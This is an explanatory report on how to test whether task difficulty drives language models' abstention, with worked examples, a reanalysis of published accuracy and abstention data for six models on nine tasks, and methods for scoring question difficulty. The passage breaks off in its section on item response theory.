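# Does task difficulty drive whether language models abstain? How to test it and what confounds the answer

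## What abstention is and how task difficulty could affect it

A large language model is a program that generates text, and by default it answers almost any question, whether or not the answer is right. Abstention is a response in which the model declines to answer, for example by outputting the word ABSTAIN or by choosing an option labelled "Unknown". *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the research, defines it as refusing to answer a query. Interest in abstention is mostly practical. Developers want models to abstain when they are likely to be wrong, because in fields such as medicine a wrong answer usually does more harm than no answer.

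*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces abstention to the "reject option" of Chow (1970), a rule for when a classifier should decline to classify, given the penalties for a mistake and for declining. In psychology, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) found in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* that people who are free to withhold answers report far more accurately than people who must answer everything, though they generally report less.

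Researchers measure abstention on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for scoring models, and the rates vary widely between benchmarks. The natural explanation is difficulty, since models may abstain less where they already score well. This is harder to test than it looks, partly because of how the terms are defined.

### Four measures from ten questions

Suppose a model has to answer ten questions and gets five right. When a researcher asks the same questions again and allows the model to abstain, it abstains on four, answers four correctly and gets two wrong.

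| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Forced accuracy | share correct when the model cannot abstain | 5 of 10, or 50% |
| Abstention rate | share of questions on which the model abstains | 4 of 10, or 40% |
| Coverage | share of questions the model answers | 6 of 10, or 60% |
| Selective accuracy | share correct among the questions it answers | 4 of 6, or 67% |

If the model's answers stayed the same between the two rounds, it gave up one correct answer to avoid three errors. Selective accuracy rose because the model abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. If it had abstained on four questions at random, selective accuracy would have stayed at about 50%. Selective accuracy means little without coverage, since a model can score 100% by answering only the question it is surest of. If the model answers nothing, selective accuracy is undefined. Many papers report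 selective risk instead, which for right-or-wrong answers is one minus selective accuracy.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and its forced accuracy was 63.7%. When they added a fifth option for abstaining, the model answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and 13.4% wrongly, and abstained on the other 56.6%. Coverage was therefore 43.4%, and selective accuracy was 69.1%, only 5.4 percentage points above forced accuracy. If GPT-4o would otherwise have kept its original answers, it gave up about 337 correct ones to avoid about 229 errors. The prompt encouraged abstaining by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one.

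### Hard questions, unanswerable questions and harmful requests

A model can decline to answer for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Wen and colleagues sort the reasons for abstaining into three groups: something is wrong with the query, the model lacks the knowledge, or an answer would conflict with human values such as safety. A study of difficulty should first establish whether each question has a correct answer.

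An answerable question has a correct answer that can be found from what is given or known, however hard it is to find. For example, one question in the GPT-4o experiment was who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Few people know the answer, but a better model might. A question that is hard for one model may be easy for another, so difficulty is the chance that a particular model, or a particular group of people, gets the question wrong.

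Other questions have no answer to find. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, built pairs of prompts that differ in a single phrase. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title, and adding "2006" removes the ambiguity. "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" asks about a novel that does not exist. For measuring difficulty, this question belongs with the unanswerable ones because no extra knowledge would let a model name the author, although Itai and colleagues class it as a gap in the model's knowledge.

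Abstention is the correct response to an unanswerable question, so a high abstention rate on such questions is good performance, and forced accuracy has no ordinary meaning. A benchmark with many unanswerable questions can therefore show a high abstention rate without being hard in the relevant sense. In *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) made half of their 2,900 multiple-choice questions unanswerable by replacing the correct option with a wrong one. On their questions about Carnatic music, a South Indian classical tradition, GPT-4 Turbo abstained 20.3% of the time under the plainest prompt. It abstained on 32.8% of the unanswerable questions and, by subtraction, on only about 8% of the answerable ones, and only the second rate bears on whether difficulty drives abstention.

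Papers can use the term "abstention rate" for quite different quantities. Madhusudhan and colleagues divide abstentions by all questions, and this report does the same. Itai and colleagues divide only by the questions that call for abstention, and they report abstentions on answerable questions separately as an "over-abstention rate".

Models also refuse harmful requests. A model that declines to write a tutorial on picking a front-door lock may know how to do it, but it declines because its developers trained it to, and making the request easier would not change that. Such refusals look similar to those caused by a lack of knowledge. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds using 213 sets of four prompts that shared a topic and a format, because existing collections differ too much in subject and style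 for a direct comparison. The change in a model's internal activity between answering and refusing was similar for both kinds. The directions of change had a cosine similarity that peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means identical, so the two mechanisms overlap but are not the same. A benchmark on a sensitive subject might therefore draw refusals even where its questions are easy, and a script that counts phrases like "I can't answer that" would record them all as abstentions.

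### Three questions about difficulty

"Models abstain less when the task is easier" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The claim that difficulty drives abstention can be about benchmarks, meaning that a model abstains less on benchmarks where it is more accurate when forced to answer. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) let six models abstain on nine tasks, found that abstention was rare on some of them, and hypothesised that the cause was the "relatively higher achievable accuracy" on those tasks.

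The claim can also be about questions within one benchmark. *REIN* (2026), which presents a method for teaching models to reflect and abstain, reports how often a 7-billion-parameter model said "I don't know" on MATH, a set of mathematics problems with five difficulty levels. The rate rose at every level, from 3.2% at level 1 to 31.8% at level 5. It rose similarly on grade-school arithmetic, from 2.1% on two-step problems to 14.8% on problems with five or more steps. The paper presents this as confirmation that the model has a calibrated awareness of what it knows. The rise doesn't establish calibration, because an overconfident model could show the same pattern if its confidence fell as the problems got harder.

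The remaining version of the question is whether a more accurate model abstains less on the same questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science that all had a correct option, and they abstained at rates from 0.0% to 63.0%. The models with the lowest and highest rates were both from OpenAI. Removing the correct option raised the rate by about 5 percentage points on average, far less than the gap between models. Because the models answered identical questions, the benchmark's difficulty cannot fully explain that gap, though differences in the models' accuracy might contribute to it.

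The answers can even point in opposite directions. Imagine a mathematics benchmark and a trivia benchmark, each with an easy half and a hard half:

| Questions | Forced accuracy | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, easy half | 60% | 5% |
| Mathematics, hard half | 20% | 15% |
| Trivia, easy half | 90% | 20% |
| Trivia, hard half | 50% | 40% |

Within each benchmark, the model abstains more on harder questions. But it abstains on 30% of trivia questions and only 10% of mathematics questions, even though trivia is the easier benchmark (70% accuracy overall, against 40% for mathematics). Someone who compared only the benchmark averages would therefore conclude that difficulty lowers abstention, the opposite of what they would conclude from looking within each benchmark.

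### The threshold model

A simple model of the decision helps explain how difficulty could produce abstention. The standard model comes from selective prediction, the branch of machine learning that studies systems that may decline to answer. The system produces a candidate answer, estimates the probability that it is correct, and abstains if this estimate, called its confidence, is below a fixed abstention threshold. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) states the same idea in terms of uncertainty, so the system answers when the score is low.

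The threshold should depend on what a mistake costs. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a scoring rule that makes this exact. For a chosen threshold τ, a correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong answer loses τ, and abstaining earns nothing. If the probability of being correct is p, answering earns p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ on average, which simplifies to p − τ. So answering pays only when p is above τ. At τ = 0.85 a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake costs 0.85, and the model should answer only if it has better than an 85% chance of being right. (Ordinary accuracy scoring gives a mistake and an abstention the same zero, which rewards guessing.)

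People seem to move their thresholds too. Martín-Luengo, Luna and Shtyrov (2023), in *Conversational pragmatics*, had 25 people answer 400 general-knowledge questions and rate their confidence in each answer. The participants learned the imagined setting, such as a job interview or a chat with friends, only after giving their ratings, and then decided whether to report the answer or withhold it. The setting affected what they reported, but it could not have done so by changing the ratings they had already given.

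Under the threshold model, the abstention rate is the share of questions on which confidence falls below the threshold. Harder questions should get lower confidence, so a language model should abstain on more of them. Even so, two benchmarks with the same accuracy can have different abstention rates.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 0.7 confidence are correct. Such a model could have a confidence of 0.5 on every question in dataset A, but 0.95 on half of the questions in dataset B and 0.05 on the other half. Its forced accuracy would be 50% on both datasets, because a calibrated model's forced accuracy equals its average confidence.

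| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Forced accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Abstention rate, threshold 0.4 | 0% | 50% |
| Abstention rate, threshold 0.6 | 100% | 50% |
| Selective accuracy, threshold 0.4 | 50% | 95% |
| Selective accuracy, threshold 0.6 | undefined | 95% |

The model abstains more on B with a threshold of 0.4 but more on A with a threshold of 0.6, even though the model, the questions and the accuracy are the same in both cases. The ranking reverses because accuracy reflects only the average of the confidences, while the abstention rate depends on how many of them fall below the threshold.

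Accuracy still limits how often a calibrated model can abstain. If forced accuracy m is at least the threshold t, the model can abstain on anything from none of the questions up to a share of about (1 − m)/(1 − t). It reaches that upper limit when its confidence is just under t on the questions it abstains on and 1 on the rest. If m is below t, the model must abstain on at least 1 − m/t of the questions. With 50% accuracy and a threshold of 0.4, the possible range is 0% to about 83%, so accuracy barely constrains the abstention rate. With 95% accuracy and the same threshold, the maximum is about 8%. With 10% accuracy and a threshold of 0.6, the model must abstain on at least 83% of the questions. The difficulty explanation is therefore strongest when one benchmark is nearly solved and another is nearly hopeless, and it predicts much less when accuracy is between these extremes.

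All of this assumes that the model is calibrated, and real models often aren't. Suppose the model's confidence on the hard half of dataset B were 0.7 instead of 0.05, with the answers unchanged. Accuracy would stay at 50%, but at a threshold of 0.6 the abstention rate would fall from 50% to zero. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that all twelve models they tested were overconfident on the harder set of tasks, with stated confidence exceeding accuracy by roughly 20 to 63 percentage points. A sharp threshold is also a simplification. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o abstained gradually less often as its confidence rose, with the midpoint of the decline near 77% confidence.

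### Confounds and mediators

In dataset B with the threshold at 0.6, the model abstains on exactly the hard half. Under the threshold model, it abstains on these questions because their difficulty lowers its confidence. Confidence is therefore a mediator, a step through which difficulty causes the abstentions.

Now suppose the hard half consists of medical questions and the easy half of film trivia, and the developer has trained the model to decline medical questions. The model still abstains on exactly the hard half, but the subject alone would be enough to explain this. Subject is now a confound, meaning a factor that differs along with difficulty and could itself cause the difference in abstention. The two explanations can't be separated using the totals, but they could be by testing easy medical questions and hard film questions. If the model abstains on easy medical questions that it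 answers correctly when forced, subject explains at least some of the abstention.

A researcher should hold a confound constant, for instance by comparing hard and easy questions on the same subject, but should not do the same with a mediator, because that removes the effect under study. If a researcher compares only questions on which the model has the same confidence, the threshold model predicts equal abstention on the hard and easy ones, even when difficulty is what lowered confidence in the first place. A finding that difficulty adds little to the prediction of abstention once confidence is known therefore doesn't show that difficulty is irrelevant, since the same result is expected if difficulty affects abstention through confidence.

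## Comparing abstention across nine tasks: a worked case

Bhattacharyya and colleagues report both forced accuracy and abstention rate for six models and nine tasks, so anyone can test the difficulty explanation by comparing benchmarks in their data. They mainly study whether a model's ratings of its own effort and ability predict its failures better than its confidence does, and they cover abstention in one section and an appendix.

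### The experiment

The models were GPT 5.2 mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, a reasoning version of Qwen 3 30B, and LLaMA 3.3 70B. The tasks differ a lot in kind and in size:

- Factual recall: 500 questions from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of specialist facts in fields such as law and health.
- HLE mathematics: 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of expert-level academic questions.
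- HLE science: 324 physics, chemistry and biology questions from the same collection.
- MultiNRC: 252 reasoning questions from *MultiNRC* (Fabbri, Mares and colleagues, 2025), which native speakers wrote in French, Spanish and Chinese.
- MMLU-ProX: 250 multiple-choice exam questions in Zulu, Yoruba, Swahili, Wolof and Telugu.
- Causal reasoning: 500 multiple-choice questions about causes and effects in short passages.
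- Theory of mind: 200 multiple-choice questions about what the characters in a story believe, want or intend.
- Emotional reasoning: 100 multiple-choice questions about how to respond to an emotionally difficult situation.
- Moral reasoning: 43 pairs of statements, from which the model picks the more moral one.

They left out their easier tasks because high accuracy leaves little room for abstention.

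Each model went through six conditions. In the forced condition, the prompt gave no option to abstain. In the baseline condition, the prompt said that solving and abstaining were both valid, and told the model to output the word ABSTAIN if it chose to abstain. In three other conditions, the model first gave one rating from 1 to 10, either of its confidence that it could solve the task, the effort it would need, or its ability. In the last condition, it first gave all three ratings. The baseline and rating prompts are otherwise nearly identical, so differences in abstention between them can mostly be attributed to the ratings. The forced prompt differs more, since it also asks the model to describe its feelings and rate itself on seven scales after answering.

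The design follows *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), which asked models to predict their success on coding tasks before attempting them. For single-step tasks, that study excluded reasoning models unless their reasoning budget could be set to zero, because a model that reasons before answering can solve the task in its hidden reasoning before it gives the "advance" rating. Bhattacharyya and colleagues included at least one reasoning model, Qwen, so some of their advance ratings may reflect a finished attempt.

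Their hypothesis about higher achievable accuracy concerned four tasks. Models almost never abstained on emotional reasoning, and abstention rates were also low on causal reasoning, MMLU-ProX and MultiNRC. They had looked for the hardest suitable questions in each area, but listed as a limitation that some of the resulting tasks were "certainly not as challenging" as HLE.

MultiNRC does not belong on that list. Five of the six models got only 4% to 21% of its questions right, while Gemini got more than half. Abstention was not especially low there either, since every model except Gemini abstained more on MultiNRC than on HLE science.

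### Correlating accuracy with abstention

Each cell below gives forced accuracy followed by the baseline abstention rate, both in percent.

| Task | GPT | Claude | DeepSeek | Gemini | Qwen | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 22.3 / 53.2 | 21.7 / 55.2 | 21.8 / 47.8 | 57.0 / 0.9 | 14.2 / 27.1 | 19.6 / 8.0 |
| HLE mathematics | 13.2 / 19.2 | 4.1 / 0.6 | 11.8 / 21.2 | 21.4 / 0.8 | 2.4 / 0.6 | 3.8 / 4.0 |
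| HLE science | 8.7 / 10.2 | 7.8 / 4.7 | 7.1 / 16.2 | 22.8 / 0.9 | 3.7 / 2.2 | 5.2 / 4.6 |
| MultiNRC | 19.8 / 13.1 | 21.0 / 11.1 | 20.6 / 26.2 | 55.6 / 0.4 | 6.8 / 5.6 | 4.0 / 15.9 |
| Moral reasoning | 44.2 / 0.0 | 2.3 / 11.6 | 58.1 / 51.2 | 58.1 / 58.1 | 46.5 / 11.6 | 48.8 / 25.6 |
| MMLU-ProX | 68.4 / 0.4 | 61.6 / 0.8 | 65.6 / 4.4 | 80.8 / 0.0 | 25.2 / 2.4 | 36.0 / 2.0 |
| Theory of mind | 70.5 / 0.5 | 30.5 / 3.0 | 65.0 / 4.0 | 63.5 / 3.0 | 59.0 / 1.0 | 46.0 / 3.0 |
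| Emotional reasoning | 66.0 / 0.0 | 44.0 / 0.0 | 73.0 / 1.0 | 73.0 / 0.0 | 65.0 / 0.0 | 30.0 / 0.0 |
| Causal reasoning | 74.0 / 0.0 | 56.2 / 11.6 | 74.6 / 12.6 | 73.4 / 0.2 | 72.0 / 3.0 | 66.4 / 3.6 |

If difficulty drives abstention, tasks with higher accuracy should have lower abstention rates, so the correlation between the two should be negative for every model. A correlation of −1 would mean that the nine tasks lie exactly on a downward-sloping line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The next table gives each model's correlation over all nine tasks, and again without the two tasks with the most unusual abstention rates.

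| Model | All nine tasks | Without factual recall | Without moral reasoning | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | −0.61 | −0.88 | −0.62 | −0.93 |
| DeepSeek | −0.40 | −0.30 | −0.68 | −0.81 |
| Qwen | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.29 | −0.32 |
| Claude | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.15 | +0.06 |
| Gemini | +0.02 | +0.03 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| LLaMA | +0.02 | +0.03 | −0.48 | −0.47 |

Four of the six correlations over all nine tasks are negative, as the hypothesis predicts, but none is significant at the 5% level, which with nine points requires a correlation beyond about ±0.67. The 95% confidence interval for GPT runs from about −0.91 to +0.10, so its results are compatible with a very strong negative relationship or with none. The interval also assumes that the nine tasks are a random sample of possible tasks, which they aren't.

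Single tasks can also change the correlations substantially. A straight line fitted to GPT's other eight tasks predicts about 11% abstention on factual recall, but the actual rate was 53%, so leaving that task out makes GPT's correlation much stronger. Leaving it out removes Qwen's correlation, which depended entirely on that task. DeepSeek abstained on half of the moral questions even though it got 58% of them right when forced to answer, so leaving that task out strengthens its correlation.

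GPT's −0.88 and −0.93 would pass a significance test, but reporting them as the real result would be a mistake. There are reasonable grounds, discussed below, for excluding both tasks, but anyone who looks for such grounds after seeing which tasks don't fit the trend will usually find some. With 24 correlations in the table, a few would also look strong by chance.

A more basic problem with GPT's numbers is that the tasks fall into two groups. On the five multiple-choice tasks, GPT got 44% to 74% of questions right and abstained on at most 0.5%. On the other four, where at least some questions require the model to write out its own answer, it got 9% to 22% right and abstained on 10% to 53%. The correlation mostly reflects the gap between these groups, and answer format is a confound because it could produce that gap as easily as difficulty could. A model facing four options can always guess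 a letter, with a one-in-four chance of being right, which raises its accuracy and gives it less reason to abstain.

Within the clumps, difficulty seems to have little effect on abstention. Of the four tasks with written answers, GPT abstained least on HLE science, where it was least accurate, and most on factual recall, where it was most accurate. On emotional reasoning, LLaMA got 30% right on questions with four options, barely better than guessing, yet it did not abstain once in 100 questions.

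### Equally hard tasks with different abstention rates

The most useful comparison in the data is between factual recall and MultiNRC, because three of the models found them about equally hard:

| Model | Accuracy, factual recall | Accuracy, MultiNRC | Abstention, factual recall | Abstention, MultiNRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 22.3% | 19.8% | 53.2% | 13.1% |
| Claude | 21.7% | 21.0% | 55.2% | 11.1% |
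| DeepSeek | 21.8% | 20.6% | 47.8% | 26.2% |

Sampling error can't account for this. For GPT, the gap in abstention is 40 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points, while the gap in accuracy is well within its margin. Average difficulty is nearly the same on both tasks, so something else must be responsible for most of the difference in abstention. (Qwen also abstained far more on factual recall, even though it found MultiNRC harder. LLaMA is the one model whose rates went the way difficulty predicts.)

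One possible confound is the wording of the questions. In the original factual recall benchmark, Jackson and colleagues instruct the model to answer only if it is confident, and tell it that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. Bhattacharyya and colleagues' sample question from this benchmark similarly tells the model to be clear if it doesn't know, because that is better than getting the answer wrong. Their sample MultiNRC question just says to answer in Spanish, and their sample HLE mathematics question asks for reasoning followed by a single exact answer. If the full sets follow the samples, the model received an extra invitation to abstain only on factual recall.

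The same wording may also have distorted the forced condition. The phrase "If you do not know the answer" may well prompt a model to output "I don't know" even without a formal option to abstain, and the grader would presumably mark that response as wrong. Forced accuracy on factual recall would then be too low, and the task would look harder than it is. A researcher could check this by counting such responses in the forced condition.

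The other possible explanation is the kind of thinking each task requires, since a model may detect missing knowledge more easily than faulty reasoning. The sample factual question is what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced a particular phrase. A model that doesn't have this fact can't work it out. Fabbri and colleagues, by contrast, excluded purely factual questions from their cultural category. One of their questions asks for flight dates for a trip to Cancún that has to include a local holiday and two full weekends. A model can make a mistake at one step of its reasoning and still reach a plausible pair of dates, with nothing to signal the error.

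The pattern of errors fits this, though it doesn't separate it from the effect of the wording. On MultiNRC, GPT abstained on 33 of 252 questions, and it had got 29 of those 33 wrong when forced. Its abstentions were mostly sensible, then, but it still answered 173 questions that it had got wrong. It abstained on only 14% of its MultiNRC errors, compared with about 66% of its errors on factual recall. (These figures assume that Bhattacharyya and colleagues calculate selective accuracy from the answers in the forced condition. They appear to, since GPT's selective accuracy on causal reasoning is 74.0% in every condition.)

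These results are consistent with the threshold model, since GPT might have had very low confidence on many factual questions and middling confidence on nearly all of MultiNRC. In that case, the distribution of confidence would explain the result, and knowing that accuracy was about 20% on both tasks would not have helped predict it.

### The same questions with a different prompt

Claude's results on HLE mathematics show most clearly that the prompt matters. With the plain offer to abstain, Claude abstained on about 3 of the 500 questions. When it first had to rate the effort required, it abstained on about 335. The questions, and therefore their difficulty, were the same in both cases.

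| Claude's condition | HLE mathematics | HLE science | Factual recall | Correlation with forced accuracy, nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain offer | 0.6% | 4.7% | 55.2% | −0.14 |
| Rates confidence first | 36.1% | 25.5% | 57.7% | −0.67 |
| Rates effort first | 67.0% | 32.9% | 60.9% | −0.70 |
| Rates ability first | 53.1% | 26.7% | 63.6% | −0.69 |
| Rates all three first | 48.6% | 24.8% | 65.2% | −0.65 |

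In the last column, Claude's accuracy on a task has almost no relationship with how often it abstains when given the plain offer. After any of the ratings, the relationship is fairly strong (between −0.54 and −0.66 if we leave out the moral task, where Claude's accuracy score is suspect). Someone who ran only the baseline condition would conclude that difficulty hardly matters to Claude, but would conclude that it matters a lot if they had run only the effort condition. The relationship between difficulty and abstention depends on the prompt as well as the model and the tasks, so a result about it holds only for the prompt that produced it.

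Claude's baseline rate is also very hard to square with good calibration. It got 4.1% of the mathematics questions right. By the minimum of 1 − m/t given earlier, a calibrated model with that accuracy could abstain on as few as 0.6% of them only if its threshold were about 4% or lower, meaning that it would be willing to answer with a 96% chance of being wrong. Overconfidence is a much more likely explanation. (Exact string matching may have made the accuracy figure too low. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that their marking may be stricter than HLE's own, and a correct answer in an unexpected form would count as an error.)

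The rating might have lowered Claude's confidence, or it might have made Claude more cautious in general by raising its threshold for answering. Claude's results don't show which. But a higher threshold alone can't explain the changes in other models. If a model's confidence in each question stays the same, raising a single threshold can only increase abstention or leave it unchanged, yet two models abstained more on some tasks and less on others. After rating effort, DeepSeek abstained more on factual recall (58.3%, up from 47.8%) and less on moral reasoning (7 of 43 questions, down from 22). After rating confidence, LLaMA's abstention rose from 8.0% to 29.2% on factual recall and fell from 15.9% to 3.2% on MultiNRC. So the ratings must have changed the models' confidence on some tasks, or the models must apply different thresholds to different kinds of question.

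Claude's extra abstentions on HLE mathematics also seem to depend more on the kind of question than on the individual question. After rating effort, its selective accuracy on this task was 3.1%, slightly worse than its forced accuracy of 4.1%. The extra abstentions correctly reflect that Claude usually gets advanced mathematics wrong, but there is no sign that they distinguish the problems it can solve from the ones it can't.

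Across all nine tasks, Claude's selective accuracy rose from 32.2% with the plain offer to 39.4% after it rated effort. Bhattacharyya and colleagues count gains like this as evidence that reflecting on effort improves abstention. If Claude's selective accuracy within every task had stayed at its baseline level and only the number of questions it answered had changed, the overall figure would still have risen to about 38%. Roughly six of the seven points therefore come from answering fewer questions on the tasks it nearly always fails, chiefly HLE mathematics, and only about one comes from better choices within tasks. Users still benefit from getting fewer wrong answers, but this benefit comes from recognising hard tasks, so a test set containing only one task would mostly miss it.

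### Moral reasoning

Moral reasoning produced the largest differences between models. GPT never abstained, Claude and Qwen each abstained on 11.6% of the questions, LLaMA on 25.6%, DeepSeek on 51.2% and Gemini on 58.1%. The task has only 43 questions, so a single abstention moves the rate by 2.3 points. DeepSeek's 51.2% is 22 questions, with a margin of error of about 15 points.

The small sample makes each rate imprecise, but it doesn't explain the spread. GPT answered all 43 questions, while Gemini abstained on 25. If GPT's true abstention rate were even 10%, it would have had about a 1% chance of answering every question.

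Difficulty doesn't explain the spread either. Gemini abstained on under 1% of HLE mathematics questions, where it got 21% right, and on 58% of moral questions, where it got 58% right. The 43 moral questions make up less than 2% of the questions across the nine tasks but account for more than half of Gemini's abstentions. If Gemini abstained according to its chance of being correct, it would have abstained more often on the mathematics questions than on the moral ones.

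The questions suggest why. In one, the model must choose which is more moral, a girl telling a classmate that she looks as if she has gained weight, or a teenager staring openly at a disfigured woman. The answer key comes from human consensus, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues classify the task as subjective. A model might abstain because it sees no correct answer, or because its developer has trained it to avoid moral verdicts. Both reasons are separate from difficulty. Forced accuracy is also hard to interpret here. Each question has two options, so a model that guessed on all 43 would average 50% and usually score between about 35% and 65%. Every model except Claude scored in that range, so those scores are no evidence that any of these models did better than chance.

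Claude got 1 of the 43 questions right. Random guessing would produce a score that low less than once in a hundred billion attempts, so difficulty can't explain it. Perhaps Claude gave its answers in a form that the scoring didn't recognise, or declined to choose even in the forced condition. Someone would have to read the responses to find out. Until then, the 2.3% shouldn't be used as a measure of difficulty, which is a better reason to leave the task out than its effect on a correlation.

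### High accuracy, low accuracy and answer format

A correlation coefficient may be the wrong summary of these data because the 54 combinations of model and task do not scatter around a line. Models rarely abstained on tasks they did well on, but their abstention rates varied widely on tasks they did badly on. Of the 16 combinations where forced accuracy was above 60%, the baseline abstention rate was below 5% in 15 and 12.6% in the other. In the 23 combinations where forced accuracy was below 25%, the rate ranged from 0.6% to 55.2%.

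Claude, Gemini and Qwen each answered over 99% of HLE mathematics questions and got most of them wrong, so low accuracy is not enough to make a model abstain. This counts against a strong version of the difficulty hypothesis.

The first half is consistent with the hypothesis and is roughly what Bhattacharyya and colleagues had in mind, but difficulty is confounded with answer format. All 16 of the high-accuracy combinations come from multiple-choice tasks, and 22 of the 23 low-accuracy ones come from tasks with written answers or a mixture of formats. The data contain almost no easy questions with written answers. The closest are Gemini's results on factual recall and MultiNRC, where its accuracy was over 55%, but Gemini abstained so rarely on everything except moral reasoning that its low abstention rates on these two tasks are weak evidence about the effect of difficulty. Models may abstain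 less on the multiple-choice tasks because those tasks are easier, but it is equally possible that they do so because they can always pick an option.

Splitting each task into easier and harder questions would help, because difficulty would vary while format and subject stayed roughly the same. Some of the data for this exists. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.7, rate the difficulty of every question, but they used the ratings to check the models' self-assessments, not to study abstention. Kumaran and colleagues did this type of analysis on their factual questions. They used GPT-4o's confidence and a difficulty score to predict whether it would abstain on each question. They obtained the difficulty score by running the model 20 times. Nine task averages aren't enough for this analysis, because they don't show which questions were hard or which ones the model declined.

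## How to measure the difficulty of a question

Testing whether a model abstains more on the harder questions within a benchmark requires a difficulty score for every question. Researchers can't directly observe how likely a model is to get a question wrong, so they estimate it from right and wrong answers or from opinions about how hard the question is.

### One run or many runs of the same model

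The simplest difficulty score is whether the model under study got the question right in the forced condition. One run is usually enough for a whole benchmark, because chance errors on individual questions mostly cancel out. With 500 questions, the margin of error on forced accuracy is at most about 4 percentage points.

One run is a poor measure of how difficult a single question is. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. If a model solves a question on 70% of attempts, a single run will make it look hard 30% of the time.

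*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the randomness in a model's answers from real differences between questions. A model's pass rates on individual questions roughly follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the model's overall accuracy. Under this distribution, many questions have pass rates near 0% or 100%, and the variance of the pass rates is p(1 − p)/2. A single right-or-wrong result has variance p(1 − p), so only about half of that variance reflects difficulty. If a model with 50% accuracy gets a question wrong, it still has a 25% chance, on average, of getting the same question right on the next attempt.

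Averaging over k runs divides the variance due to chance by k, so the share of the variance that reflects difficulty rises to k/(k + 1). That share is 83% with five runs, 91% with ten and 95% with twenty. Kumaran and colleagues used twenty runs for their difficulty score.

Noise in the difficulty score matters most when a researcher uses the score to control for difficulty in a comparison. Suppose a benchmark contains trivia and mathematics questions, and each question is either easy for the model (an 80% pass rate) or hard (a 20% pass rate). The model abstains on 10% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, whatever the subject. But 80% of the trivia questions are hard, compared with 20% of the mathematics questions. The model therefore abstains on 42% of trivia questions and 18% of mathematics questions, and the whole gap comes from difficulty.

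A researcher who suspects this might compare the two subjects using only the questions that the model got wrong in one forced run, and then only the ones it got right:

| Questions compared | Abstention, trivia | Abstention, mathematics | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42.0% | 18.0% | 24.0 |
| Wrong in one forced run | 47.6% | 30.0% | 17.6 |
| Right in one forced run | 30.0% | 12.4% | 17.6 |

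Nearly three-quarters of the gap remains and looks like an effect of subject, even though subject has no effect in this example. The adjustment fails because a question answered wrong in one run is more likely to be hard if it is trivia than if it is mathematics. About 94% of the wrong answers on trivia are on hard questions, compared with half of those on mathematics, where the rest are chance errors on easy questions.

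If the researcher ran each question five times and sorted the questions by whether the model was usually right, the gap would shrink to 7.3 points. With 21 runs, it would shrink to about 0.1 points. Sorting real questions into two groups would work less well, because some are of intermediate difficulty.

Repeated runs also have limits. A model that fails twenty times out of twenty could still have a true pass rate of up to about 14%. Guessing alone gives a pass rate of 25% on questions with four options. The runs also need some randomness. At a temperature of zero, a model nearly always picks its most likely next word, so twenty runs may produce little more than the same answer twenty times.

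### Other models' pass rates

The share of other models that fail a question is a reasonable stand-in for its difficulty if the models are varied enough. Their results are often free to download, whereas running an expensive model twenty times can cost a lot. *RankLLM* (2026) compared difficulty rankings derived from models' answers with the judgements of 20 people. Rankings from a pool of models of many sizes agreed with the human consensus 90% of the time, but those from pools of similar-sized models agreed only 39% to 64% of the time.

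A pool of models can also be too weak for the questions. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark for models that search the web, has 423 questions, and five models all failed to solve the same 244. Some of those 244 are presumably much harder than others, but they all have a pass rate of zero.

A very low pass rate sometimes means that the question is faulty. *CARTE* (2026), a benchmark of knowledge about France, scored difficulty by the share of 32 models that answered correctly. Volunteers re-reviewed the 190 questions that fewer than 10% of the models answered correctly and rejected 41, typically because statistical sources conflicted or more than one answer was defensible. Abstaining on such a question may well be the best response. A researcher who leaves these questions in will therefore see abstention rise with measured difficulty because of faults in the questions rather than actual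 difficulty.

Pass rates from tests that allow abstention can mix difficulty with willingness to answer. Stanford AIMS Lab's *LLM-Uncertainty-Bench* page gives the results of 25 older models on 49,931 multiple-choice questions, each with "I don't know" among its options. The grading counts "I don't know" as a failure because it doesn't match the correct letter. A question that many models decline will look hard for that reason alone. Using these pass rates to explain abstention would therefore be partly circular, so difficulty scores should come from runs in which models have to answer.

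### Item response theory

Item response theory is a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. Its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. These are the chances for three models and three questions:

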